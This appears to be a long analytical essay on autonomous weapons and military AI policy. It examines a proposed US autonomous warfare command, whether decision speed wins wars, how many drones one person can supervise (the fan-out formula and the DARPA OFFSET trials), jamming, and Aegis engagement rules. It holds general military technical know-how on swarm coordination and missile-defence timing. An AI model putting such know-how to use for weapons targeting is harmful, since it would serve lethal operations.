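Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare on 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. He gave slow purchasing as the reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command would be the military's twelfth combatant command and would need congressional approval (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'*). Each armed service would also set up its own component.

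Owen West and Max Strasiser, the officials in charge of creating the Autonomous Warfare Command, issued a one-page timetable on 30 November. Vincent (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. They wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

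The "authorities" in that sentence belong to people and offices. They are much like those of a separate armed service and include the power to buy equipment. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, adapt them quickly, deliver "persistent combat power" and win "the cost exchange". For example, a defender who fires a $2 million interceptor at each $20,000 drone loses the cost exchange even if she never misses. "Persistent" presumably means that the force can keep fighting. The mission statement does not specify how long a drone may act before a person renews its permission, or what it may attack.

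So far, the plans for the command concern numbers and pace, but large numbers of drones may still create pressure to reduce human approval. In 2015 Work already wanted one mission commander to direct a whole swarm, where several operators had been needed for each aircraft. A unit with ten operators and 1,000 drones could not have a person steer each one, so it would have to leave most of them on the ground or let them do more by themselves. It could let them fly and search unaided while a person still approved the strikes, or let them strike targets on a short list, and neither option would require giving them open-ended goals.

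Broader authority for machines would have to come from somewhere else, such as a rewritten Directive 3000.09, the agents that Agent Network produces or new rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are usually secret, and the January strategy has a classified annex, so a Chinese analyst would have the same trouble with these documents that Americans have with the PLA's. If she read "speed wins" and "kill chain execution" and assumed the worst, she could reasonably advise her government to widen its machines' authority first.

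## Whether faster decisions win wars

The second premise of the case for wider standing authority is that the side with the faster decision loop wins. This describes some battles well but is much less reliable for wars.

### Where speed has won

Boyd (2018), in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of his briefings, gave three examples of winning by getting inside the enemy's decision loop: Germany's defeat of France in 1940, the F-86's success over Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976. Advocates of speed rely most on France, which had more tanks than Germany. William Lind's *Maneuver Warfare Handbook*, a textbook based on Boyd's ideas, attributes such defeats to sudden changes that the losing side, though often physically stronger, could not adjust to in time. German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May. French commanders began organising a counterattack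 that evening, but it did not start until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing. A week later the Germans reached the Channel and cut off the best Allied divisions in Belgium.

Other fights last minutes or seconds. On 26 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American cavalry troop came upon Iraqi tanks in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. Its gunners could see through the sand with thermal sights, and in 23 minutes they destroyed about thirty tanks without losing a soldier. In missile defence, an interceptor that arrives late is useless. Artillery crews also have to move quickly, because radar can trace a shell back to the gun that fired it. A crew that needs three minutes to pack up and leave will probably be hit if the enemy returns fire in two minutes, but will have left if the enemy takes four.

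In 1940 the French were a night late, and people made every decision on both sides. The Germans gained time by delegating. Boyd noted that a higher headquarters takes longer to decide than a platoon because it has more to consider. Under the doctrine now called mission command, small German units did not have to move at the pace of the headquarters above them. The campaign is therefore better evidence for delegating wide authority than any missile interception, because the Germans' speed came from the latitude their units had.

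But Boyd thought superiors could give such freedom only to people who shared an outlook, and he quoted the German general Günther Blumentritt on the identical training that had produced one. A thousand copies of an AI agent would probably share an outlook with one another, but the German example applies to them only if they also share their commander's outlook.

Boyd also listed seventeen blitzkrieg campaigns from 1939 to 1973, of which twelve succeeded and five failed. Germany won seven of these campaigns but also suffered all five failures, and it lost the Second World War. The failures came after its enemies had survived the first blow and brought up more men and equipment. Boyd thought attackers would struggle to keep up their tempo and hold their forces together against a defender who repeatedly made them shift their main effort.

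### Boyd on orientation

Boyd gave less weight to speed than many people who quote him do. Boyd (2026), in *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a recent edition of a 1980s briefing, called orientation "the most important part" of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He complained that the military responded to fiascos such as Desert I, the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, by buying more sensors, computers and satellites.

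A slower side can therefore hold the initiative. Suppose one general revises her plan once a day and her opponent revises his every hour, but she reads his radio traffic and has set out decoys. He will spend the day reacting to them. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's ideas, has a similar example, with the caveat that the faster side might recover if its opponent failed to press the advantage. Daniels (2021) also points out in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that the best moment to act may not be the earliest. An ambush party that fires at the first lorry it sees acts quickly but lets the rest of the convoy escape.

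Faster machines did not guarantee success even in air combat, where Boyd's theory began. Grant Hammond, who edited the *Discourse*, says American pilots shot down ten MiGs for each loss in Korea, though later estimates are lower. He says the ratio fell close to one to one over Vietnam, where the Americans flew faster aircraft armed with guided missiles. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) credits a dramatic later improvement to the US Navy's Top Gun programme, which began in 1969 and gave pilots realistic practice against skilled opponents. In Boyd's terms, the practice improved their orientation.

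An agent ordered to halt an offensive needs much more orientation than a gun that fires at anything approaching fast, because the agent must work out what the enemy is trying to do. A commander who widens an agent's scope to gain speed therefore depends more heavily on orientation, the step Boyd considered most important.

### Biddle on how armies fight

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argued in his 2004 book *Military Power* that the outcome of a battle depends mainly on how an army uses its troops and weapons, which he calls force employment. Since 1918, in his view, armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, hiding, moving in small groups under covering fire, and keeping reserves behind a deep defence. An army that does this gives up ground slowly even to a better-equipped enemy, while one that does not may collapse.

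Biddle had earlier studied the battle of 73 Easting. The Iraqis had posted no effective lookouts, and the loose sand they had piled in front of their tanks did not stop shells and made the tanks easier to see. In his computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided such mistakes, and also when the Americans had no thermal sights. Speed and equipment gave the Americans such an easy win partly because the Iraqis had left themselves exposed.

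The fall of France in 1940 fits Biddle's account as well as it fits Boyd's. The French command had sent its best mobile troops into the Low Countries. When Winston Churchill asked on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, General Maurice Gamelin replied that there was none. Even if French commanders had decided faster, they would have had few troops to carry out their orders.

Most of Biddle's evidence comes from land battles. Cover and dispersal help much less in the air or at sea, and cheap drones that can search every trench may be making them less effective on land.

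### Goldfarb and Lindsay on judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, and judgment means deciding what each outcome is worth. When prediction takes less time and labour, demand for judgment rises, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. If analysts used to identify five probable ammunition lorries a day and software now identifies fifty, someone has to decide ten times as often whether destroying a lorry is worth the danger to the village around it.

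A machine can apply a judgment that people have settled in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay draw a comparison with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient. They expect automation to do best when data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. When goals are clear but data are poor, automation leads to targeting errors. When data are poor and judgments are difficult, as in strategy and command, they expect people to do better than machines.

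Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to respond to a machine that is good at one problem by changing the problem. In the *International Security* version of *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they conclude that AI will make the human element in war more important and that wars fought with it will involve much uncertainty and controversy.

Part of this argument is out of date. In 2020, nearly every impressive result in AI could be described as a form of prediction, but today's agents also weigh options that nobody listed for them. Developers could even train a system to predict what a particular commander would decide, which would turn some of her judgment into an easy prediction. She would still have to supply the values, and the system might be wrong about what she cares about, which could do more damage than misidentifying a lorry.

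### Johnson on automating the loop

Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that armed forces cannot keep the effects small when they automate small tactical decisions. People who are tired, rushed or overloaded tend to defer to a machine's advice, which blurs the line between its analysis and their decision. Connected systems also react to one another so quickly that an error can spread before anyone corrects it.

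Faster information might even slow decisions down. If AI gives a distant general a live picture of a firefight, she may be tempted to take over decisions that a lieutenant used to make. The lieutenant then gets less practice at deciding for himself, and is less prepared to act alone when jamming cuts the link to headquarters.

These are mostly forecasts about how organisations will behave, and Johnson has little direct evidence from armies that use AI in command. He also limits them to "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, and concedes that an artificial general intelligence could complete the whole loop without people and outwit any human opponent. Current agents are far more capable than the image recognisers and game-playing programs he discusses, so his claims about what machines cannot do are now weaker than his claims about officers under time pressure and generals who interfere.

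### Hunter and Bowen on command

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that AI will be of limited use in both tactical and strategic command, however much data or computing power it has. Machine learning works by induction, generalising from past cases, whereas command requires abduction, finding the most likely explanation for incomplete evidence. An enemy whose guns fall silent may have run out of shells, withdrawn, or stopped firing to lure an attacker forward. Records of past silences show how often each happened, but an enemy who knows those records can exploit them.

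Current AI is capable of abduction, however. When a program fails, a coding agent suggests several causes, tests them and discards the ones that do not fit. But the agent can rerun the program in seconds, and the program is not trying to deceive it. A commander usually gets one attempt, against an opponent who is trying to deceive them. Even if an AI commander were better than a human one, this would be hard to establish before a war.

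### The bottleneck in the strike cycle

The value of a faster decision also depends on how long everything else takes. If deciding takes a share *f* of the strike cycle and becomes *k* times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up. Suppose a drone unit needs 20 minutes to find and identify a target, 12 to decide whether to attack, and 28 to launch a drone and fly it there. The cycle lasts 60 minutes, and *f*, the share spent deciding, is 0.2. A machine that decides ten times faster cuts the 12 minutes to 1.2 and the cycle to 49.2, making the cycle 1.22 times as fast. Even an instant decision leaves 48 minutes, so faster decisions alone can't make the cycle more than 1.25 times as fast.

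| Share of the cycle spent deciding (*f*) | Decision 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.98 | 1.96 | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |

The last row resembles electronic warfare. Suppose a receiver takes a tenth of a second to measure an enemy radar signal, an operator takes ten seconds to choose a response, and the jammer takes another tenth of a second to start. The operator's decision takes up 98 per cent of the cycle. If software chooses in a tenth of a second, the cycle falls from 10.2 seconds to 0.3. Air defence is similar. White (2026) writes in the War Room article described earlier that at extreme speeds the decision becomes the bottleneck.

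The drone unit has better ways to save time than removing the officer. A drone that flew twice as fast would save 14 minutes, more than an instant decision would. The unit could also launch first and let the officer decide during the 28-minute flight. The formula applies only when each step waits for the one before, so if her decision overlaps with the flight, her 12 minutes add nothing to the cycle. The unit would then be as fast as one with a machine that decided instantly, without delegating the decision to attack. It would sometimes waste a flight, but a reusable drone could come back.

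Ammunition may also be the bottleneck. A unit with twenty munitions a day can attack no more than twenty targets, however many its software proposes.

### Recent wars

Public figures on the speed of targeting in Ukraine are mostly claims rather than measurements. Journalists reported in 2022 that GIS Arta, Ukrainian software that assigns targets to guns, had cut the time from spotting a target to firing on it from about twenty minutes to one. *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), Raska's commentary for the Singapore research school RSIS, claims that AI processes drone footage in seconds when people might need hours, but it cites no source.

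The front has moved much more slowly. Russia took roughly 4,000 square kilometres in 2024, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine. Fast targeting may be part of the reason, because each side can hit the other's troops soon after they gather for an attack. The main exception, Ukraine's recapture of thousands of square kilometres near Kharkiv in September 2022, also fits Biddle's account, because the Russian defence there was thin. In the summer of 2023, with more Western equipment, Ukraine advanced less than 20 kilometres in the south against deep minefields and trenches.

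American wars show a similar gap between tempo and results. By the *PLA Daily* figures given earlier, the American decision loop was down to minutes by the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. Yet the Afghan war lasted twenty years and ended with the Taliban back in power, and American troops fought in Iraq for more than eight years. Cavanaugh (2021) argues in *The Weakness of OODA* that the ground war of 1991 lasted 100 hours but was not strategically decisive. He adds that dictatorships can usually act first because they don't have to persuade anyone, yet North Korea does not get whatever it wants.

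The bombing of Iran was faster still, but the strike rate measures American effort, and the campaign's political results are much less clear. The podcast Angry Planet summarises part of an interview with Hunter and Bowen as "Killing more doesn't mean winning more."

These cases count against the claim that the faster side wins, because the side with the much faster decision loop lost in Afghanistan. They don't prove that speed was useless. With slower targeting, the Americans might have done worse and Ukraine might have lost more ground.

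### What advocates of speed reply

Advocates can answer that small gains accumulate. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how two forces wear each other down when every weapon can fire on every enemy weapon. Under his "square law", a force's strength is its rate of effective fire multiplied by the square of its numbers. Suppose two sides have 100 launchers each and one side's strike cycle is 1.25 times faster, the most that the drone unit could gain from an instant decision. When the slower side has lost all its launchers, the faster side still has about 45.

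This is a good reason not to dismiss modest gains, but other small changes can cancel the advantage. The slower side would break even with 112 launchers instead of 100. It would also break even if the faster side's hurry cut its hit rate from 50 to 40 per cent, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The law also assumes that every launcher is exposed to fire, but the armies Biddle describes learn to avoid such exposure.

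A small gain in speed can also matter when there is a deadline. If the target will drive away after 50 minutes, cutting the cycle from 60 minutes to 48 makes a hit possible.

Another reply is that AI may improve orientation as well as speed. In his RSIS commentary, Raska described software that combines streams of data, spots patterns and adapts to an enemy's tactics. Three months later, in his paper on the risks of such loops, he warned of a "digital fog of war" in which several AI systems of varying reliability reinterpret the same events. AI could both improve orientation and create this confusion. A War on the Rocks contributor wants advanced AI to shape higher command decisions and foresees commanders carrying out strategies that are "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible".

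If AI comes to understand a battle better than officers do, that would be a stronger argument for wide scope than speed is, because it would apply even when there was plenty of time, as Kendall's argument from accuracy does. It would also need different evidence, such as exercises in which AI and human staffs face the same deceptive opponent with the same amount of time.

### When speed decides

A faster decision is likely to settle a fight under four conditions. First, deciding takes up most of the cycle, and the crew cannot use the waiting time for anything else. Second, a machine can meet a deadline that a person cannot, such as a missile's arrival. Third, the enemy cannot easily make up for the loss by hiding, digging in or sending more. Fourth, winning the fight achieves what the commander wants, as it does for a ship that has to survive the next minute.

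Intercepting a missile and jamming a radar that is guiding one both meet all four conditions. The commander can name the target and the response beforehand, so a narrow permission gives nearly all the benefit of speed. In a campaign like that of 1940, wide latitude does make an army faster, but the deadlines are hours or days away. An officer would have time to set new limits for an agent several times a day, and the agent could still move faster than an army that refers each choice to its headquarters.

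Narrow permissions are most likely to fail when an unforeseen situation requires a decision within seconds. For example, a swarm of attacking drones might change tactics halfway through a two-minute raid while jamming cuts off the defenders' commander.

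## Drone swarms and the limits of human supervision

The third premise, that human review cannot keep pace, is most convincing when there are many machines to review. An officer who can judge one drone's target in ten seconds cannot judge a hundred targets at once, however well she is trained. Armies now buy cheap drones by the thousand, while trained operators remain scarce.

### What makes a swarm

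A large number of drones is not necessarily a swarm. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. President Zelensky said that a corresponding number of operators took part, so a larger raid would have needed more operators.

In a swarm, the units share information and divide the work among themselves. Suppose ten drones are searching ten fields and one crashes. The other nine stop receiving its signal and redraw their search areas to cover its field. If one of them finds a vehicle, it sends the position to the rest, and software picks a drone to take a closer look. In one common method, called an auction, each drone calculates how much time or battery power the job would take, and the one that needs the least goes. The drones can do all this without a person, but someone still has to specify the swarm's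 job.

### Fan-out

Researchers who study how people work with robots use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can run at once. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Each robot therefore takes up this share of her time:

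interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is one divided by that share, which simplifies to

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can search for 60 seconds unaided and then needs 10 seconds of instruction, one operator can handle 60/10 + 1 = 7 drones, a number called the fan-out. After instructing one drone, she has 60 seconds to instruct the other six before the first needs her again. With an eighth drone, each round would take 80 seconds, and every drone would spend 10 of them waiting.

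Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat the result as an upper limit. An operator who returns to a robot needs a moment to work out what it has been doing, and cluttered surroundings shorten the time she can leave it alone. Her trust in the robot also affects how many she can run. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can manage by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. An operator who checks her drones every 30 seconds, when they could manage alone for 60, can run only four of them. The study found that the two most common models, which do not make this distinction, overestimate fan-out.

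A higher fan-out is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. If the drones flew at half speed and could search for 120 seconds unaided, one operator could run 13 of them, but together they would cover slightly less ground than the original seven.

The formula assumes identical robots that work independently, but the members of a swarm do not work independently. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to set a universal limit on swarm size, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. If software divides the work within each group, the operator can treat a group as a single robot. With the same times of 60 and 10 seconds, one operator could then supervise seven groups, or 105 drones if each group had 15.

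Approving attacks is harder to spread out over time. If 100 drones find 100 targets at about the same moment and an officer takes 10 seconds to approve each attack, she will need nearly 17 minutes. If the targets will disappear in three minutes, she will get through only 18. Six officers could approve all 100 in time, but 1,000 drones with 1,000 targets would need 56.

An operator can save time by approving targets in groups. If 100 vehicles are driving in ten columns, she can approve each column in 30 seconds and all ten in five minutes. Directive 3000.09 would still class the drones as semi-autonomous. Group approvals do not help much once the vehicles have scattered.

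### The OFFSET trials

The most detailed public measurements of one person commanding many real robots come from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the programme's last field exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border.

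A team led by Raytheon BBN used quadcopters and small ground vehicles that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. Printed tags on walls and boxes stood for enemy fighters, bombs, civilians and pieces of intelligence. Some tags could disable a robot by radio until a "medic" revived it.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and worked inside a building, out of sight of the robots. To have a building searched, the commander selected it and the task, and software chose nearby robots with the right cameras. The robots planned their own routes, and a fresh drone could take over when another's battery ran low. A plan written before the mission let the commander launch whole groups with one signal. In a release from Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to a quarterback's, picking a play and making small adjustments.

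Two commanders took turns, and sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and, in some shifts, speech. An algorithm used these data to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts it produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377, about 3 per cent, were in the overload range. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an unqualified yes.

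The average understates the workload at the busiest times. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible and sent out 74 physical ones in 35 minutes. During that period, 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with about 5 per cent for the rest of the shift. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so ordinary soldiers might find the job harder.

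The measurements have weaknesses too. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload using a model of a different job, supervising one large drone. This could hide some overload, since the task depends heavily on sight. Stress probably made physical workload look higher than it was, because it raises heart rate and breathing.

Claims about how many drones one person can control also need care. Lacey, who expects wars without human supervision, writes that DARPA found one human could control 110 drones 97 per cent of the time. The 97 per cent is the share of workload estimates below the overload threshold, and does not measure how well anyone controlled the drones. In the shift with 110 physical drones, two commanders divided the town between them. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* (2022) reports that one Raytheon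 operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones, but the only shift that Adams and colleagues list with that many physical robots is the one the two commanders shared. On 16 November a single commander did send out 103 different vehicles, at least twelve of them simulated.

The swarm had one commander, but other team members changed batteries, watched for accidents and walked among the drones with a device that revived them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an OFFSET team's account of its own work, lists five human roles, from the swarm commander to field support staff.

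The number of robots was not the main cause of overload. One commander described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots and had to pick them by hand for every order. In one such case, the commander had to launch only the simulated drones from a group of real and simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people nearby. Robots that blocked one another on take-off also added work. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the system's architecture allows up to 250 vehicles, but DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small.

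*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with a similar result, in which 18 volunteers directed robots through a language model. Their heart rate and skin conductance rose when a task failed and they had to step in, and stayed fairly steady when the robots could finish by themselves. Sudden changes in the number of drones may also be a problem. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished, and asked for its colour. Accuracy fell when a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before, while smaller changes made little difference. Software could watch for missing drones, so this is weak evidence about command as a whole. But a commander in combat is likely to face failures, losses and reinforcements at once, and may have the least attention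 to spare when the swarm most needs it.

OFFSET mostly tested whether a person could direct a swarm's movements and tasks, and did not test whether that person could judge 100 proposed killings. The robots could easily read the printed tags, and nobody had to work out from a blurred image whether a man was carrying a rifle or a spade. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition might raise the commander's workload.

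### Swarms in Ukraine, the United States and China

The swarms that Ukraine has used in combat are much smaller. Journalists reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from a local company, Swarmer, in more than a hundred attacks. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs, and the largest had eight. Soldiers chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the software worked out the route, the order of the bombing runs and the moment of release. One unit said the software cut its crew from nine people to three, which is still one person per drone and far from OFFSET's ratio.

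The Pentagon has focused on how a commander gives orders to a swarm. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit opened a $100 million competition for software that turns plain-language orders into instructions for groups of uncrewed vehicles. The commander would specify the result, the timing and the limits, and the software would assign the vehicles. The public descriptions of the competition and of Swarm Forge, a project for testing swarm tactics, leave unclear whether a person would also approve each attack.

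China has made the boldest claim about how many drones one person can supervise. In January 2026, state television showed a National University of Defense Technology test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones launched from several vehicles. The drones could reportedly divide scouting, decoy and attack roles among themselves and keep operating under jamming. The broadcast did not explain what the soldier decided after launch or how he would approve an attack. Supervising 200 drones could mean choosing their targets or only launching them, so the figure is of little use as evidence unless we know which.

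### From the drone to the group's task

All these systems let a person assign a task to the group instead of controlling each drone. The task determines how much authority the person delegates. Suppose 40 enemy armoured vehicles have scattered across a plain and a commander has 100 attack drones. She might give one of two orders.

- For the next 20 minutes, attack armoured vehicles inside this box, four kilometres by three, which our own troops have left.
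- Stop the enemy's advance.

Under the order with the box, the officer decides in advance what the drones may attack, where and until when, and software decides which drone attacks which vehicle, from which side and in what sequence. There are 4,000 possible pairings of drone and vehicle, and the best ones change whenever a drone or vehicle is lost. No officer could keep up, and it usually makes little difference which pairing the software picks.

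The order to stop the advance leaves those questions open. The drones might attack the vehicles, the fuel lorries behind them, a bridge, the engineers mending a road, or a headquarters in a village school. These options differ greatly in their legal and political consequences, but there are only about five, few enough for an officer to consider. With 200 drones instead of 100, she would have 8,000 possible pairings of drones and targets but still about five options.

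The number of drones is therefore a good reason to let software match drones to targets, but a poor reason to let it choose which kinds of target to attack. In Lacey's own example, a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 drones at the first, and software reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. That involves thousands of small decisions, all within a list of targets that someone has already approved. Higher-level agents then abandon operations in the Taiwan Strait to look for better opportunities elsewhere, which is a single decision regardless of how many drones are flying.

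A large swarm requires software to select individual vehicles, even when a human orders the attack and sets its area. The swarm would therefore be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. If the software misidentifies its target in 2 per cent of attacks and the errors are independent, 100 attacks will produce two mistakes on average, with an 87 per cent chance of at least one. In a swarm the errors may not be independent, because a drone that labels a bus as a troop carrier can pass the label to the others.

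Since nobody checks the individual attacks, preventing harm depends largely on the limits in the order. In an article in the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers 2025* (2025), Jules Hurst argues that software which identifies objects should run unsupervised only if the likely harm is small compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can reduce the risk through control measures. An attack is rarely reversible. An order can include control measures such as a cleared area, a single type of target and a time limit, but an instruction to stop an advance contains none.

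An advocate of wider authority can reply that narrow orders become useless when the enemy moves. The column may drive around the box, and the drones will then circle over an empty field until someone redraws it. A wider goal lengthens neglect time and so increases fan-out. But narrow orders can already last long enough for a few dozen commanders to direct a very large force. If each order holds for 20 minutes and takes a minute to write, one commander can keep 21 groups supplied with orders. At that rate, 1,000 groups would need 48 commanders, which an army able to build that many swarms could presumably provide.

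Lacey would probably answer that an order in his kind of war would be out of date within seconds. That might be true, but the argument is about speed and applies equally to one swarm or a thousand. It also works only if the choice among kinds of target changes within seconds, and in the example only the pairings change that fast.

### Jamming

Jamming gives armies a separate reason to let drones make decisions on board, and it applies to a lone drone as much as to a swarm. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video. The pilot's signal weakens with distance and behind hills or buildings, while the jammer is often beside the target. A drone therefore tends to lose contact with its pilot in the last part of its flight.

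Overcoming jamming does not solve the problem of supervising many drones at once, as two remedies used in Ukraine show. Both sides fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, often for ten kilometres or more. A jammer cannot block the cable, so the pilot keeps control to the end, but each drone still needs a pilot. The other remedy is software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone there if the video feed is lost. Neither remedy lets the drone choose its own target.

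Jamming can also cut the links between the drones in a swarm. If ten drones can no longer exchange bids, several may attack the same vehicle while other vehicles go untouched. Each drone then needs a fallback rule, such as keeping to its last assignment or flying home. OFFSET had a milder version of this problem when its radio network failed without enemy interference. Position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and one commander said the team was "flying blind". The longest period of overload also came while the team was struggling with that network.

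The strongest argument for broader authority is that a drone may lose contact before anyone has chosen its target. An order that sets an area, a target type and a time limit covers this situation, because the drone can store those limits and keep searching within them. If it finds nothing, it can return or land. The limits matter more once contact is lost, because nobody can call the drone back.

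The box depends on the drone knowing where it is. Jammers often block satellite navigation as well as radio, and a drone that has drifted two kilometres may attack a vehicle it wrongly places inside the boundary. Some drones can find their position by comparing the ground below with stored images, but this works less well over snow, at night or over a town that shelling has flattened. A drone that cannot confirm its position has lost one of the limits on its authority, so the safer rule is to stop attacking, even though this lets an enemy with a good enough jammer stop the whole swarm's attacks.

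## Fast weapons under narrow rules

Premise 4 is that fixed rules cannot replace human review, because an enemy will learn the rules and find ways around them. Navies and air defence forces have worked under such rules for about forty years. Their automatic weapons react within seconds, but only to threats that someone described beforehand. Since October 2023, American warships have relied on these weapons in combat against hundreds of missiles and drones.

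### The time budget

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a ship cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The distance in kilometres is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. An antenna 20 metres up and a missile 5 metres above the waves give 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that in 92 seconds, and one flying at 1,000 metres a second in 28.

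The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 8 seconds to confirm the contact, the ship's interceptors average 800 metres a second, and an interceptor must hit the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship. The crew would also like time for a second shot if the first misses, and needs 5 seconds to see whether it has.

| Missile speed | Horizon to ship | Time to decide, one shot | Time to decide, leaving room for a second shot |
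|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 70 s | 58 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 28 s | 13 s | None |

To leave time for a second shot at the faster missile, the crew would have to launch about one second after it appeared, before the radar had confirmed the contact. They would instead have to fire two interceptors at once, or fire one and rely on the gun.

Warning time depends on height as well as speed. A hypersonic glider flying 20 kilometres up at 1,700 metres a second comes over the same ship's horizon 600 kilometres away, nearly six minutes' flight, although few ship radars would detect it at that range. A defender can also gain time by putting a radar on an aircraft. At 8,000 metres, it could detect the sea-skimming missile from about 380 kilometres, a distance that would take even the faster one more than six minutes to cover. The Eisenhower carrier group did something similar in the Red Sea by sending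 fighters ahead of its ships. Its captain told Janes, a defence publisher, that the fighters could deal with drones by themselves.

After the destroyer Carney came home in May 2024, its captain said that an engagement with a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile lasted "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Stancy, *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*). He credited responses that the crew had planned before the missile appeared.

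### How a crew sets the rules

Aegis combines radar, computers and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. It can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the Naval War College, describes how crews program it with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about an object's position, height, speed, heading and identity. An invented example is "if an object is airborne, within 20 kilometres, below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, closing on the ship and not sending a friendly identification signal, then launch an interceptor".

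Before a deployment, the crew studies the weapons it is likely to face and writes statements to match. It should revise these statements whenever the ship enters a new region. The captain also issues battle orders. FAS's *Battle Orders*, a set of Navy training notes, advises captains to use these orders to set how much latitude to release weapons they give the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from a room inside the ship. A companion slide from FAS sorts the ship's weapons into four levels of readiness according to the local threat and current intelligence.

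With the statements loaded, Aegis can go from detection to launch by itself while the crew watches. In 2019 the Navy normally did not allow this. Montgomery describes a deliberate stop before firing, which crews wrote into the statements and backed with a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. Officers told her that captains regard the decision to kill as their own. They also distrusted the system, partly because they did not understand how the statements interact. Twenty statements can form 190 pairs, so even simple rules may combine in ways the people who wrote them did not expect.

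Montgomery thinks that stopping for human permission has become dangerous. In her fictional scenario, supersonic missiles hit a destroyer in the South China Sea because its crew had left the system waiting for permission to fire. She wants crews to trust the machine more. But the ship needed only a different mode, in which a person supervises the system and can intervene instead of approving each engagement, and its doctrine statements could have stayed just as narrow.

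The Phalanx gun offers the same choice between automatic and manual modes. In manual mode, it recommends firing and an operator pulls the trigger, either at a panel near the gun or from the combat information centre. On 30 January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer Gravely shot down a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover that distance in about six seconds.

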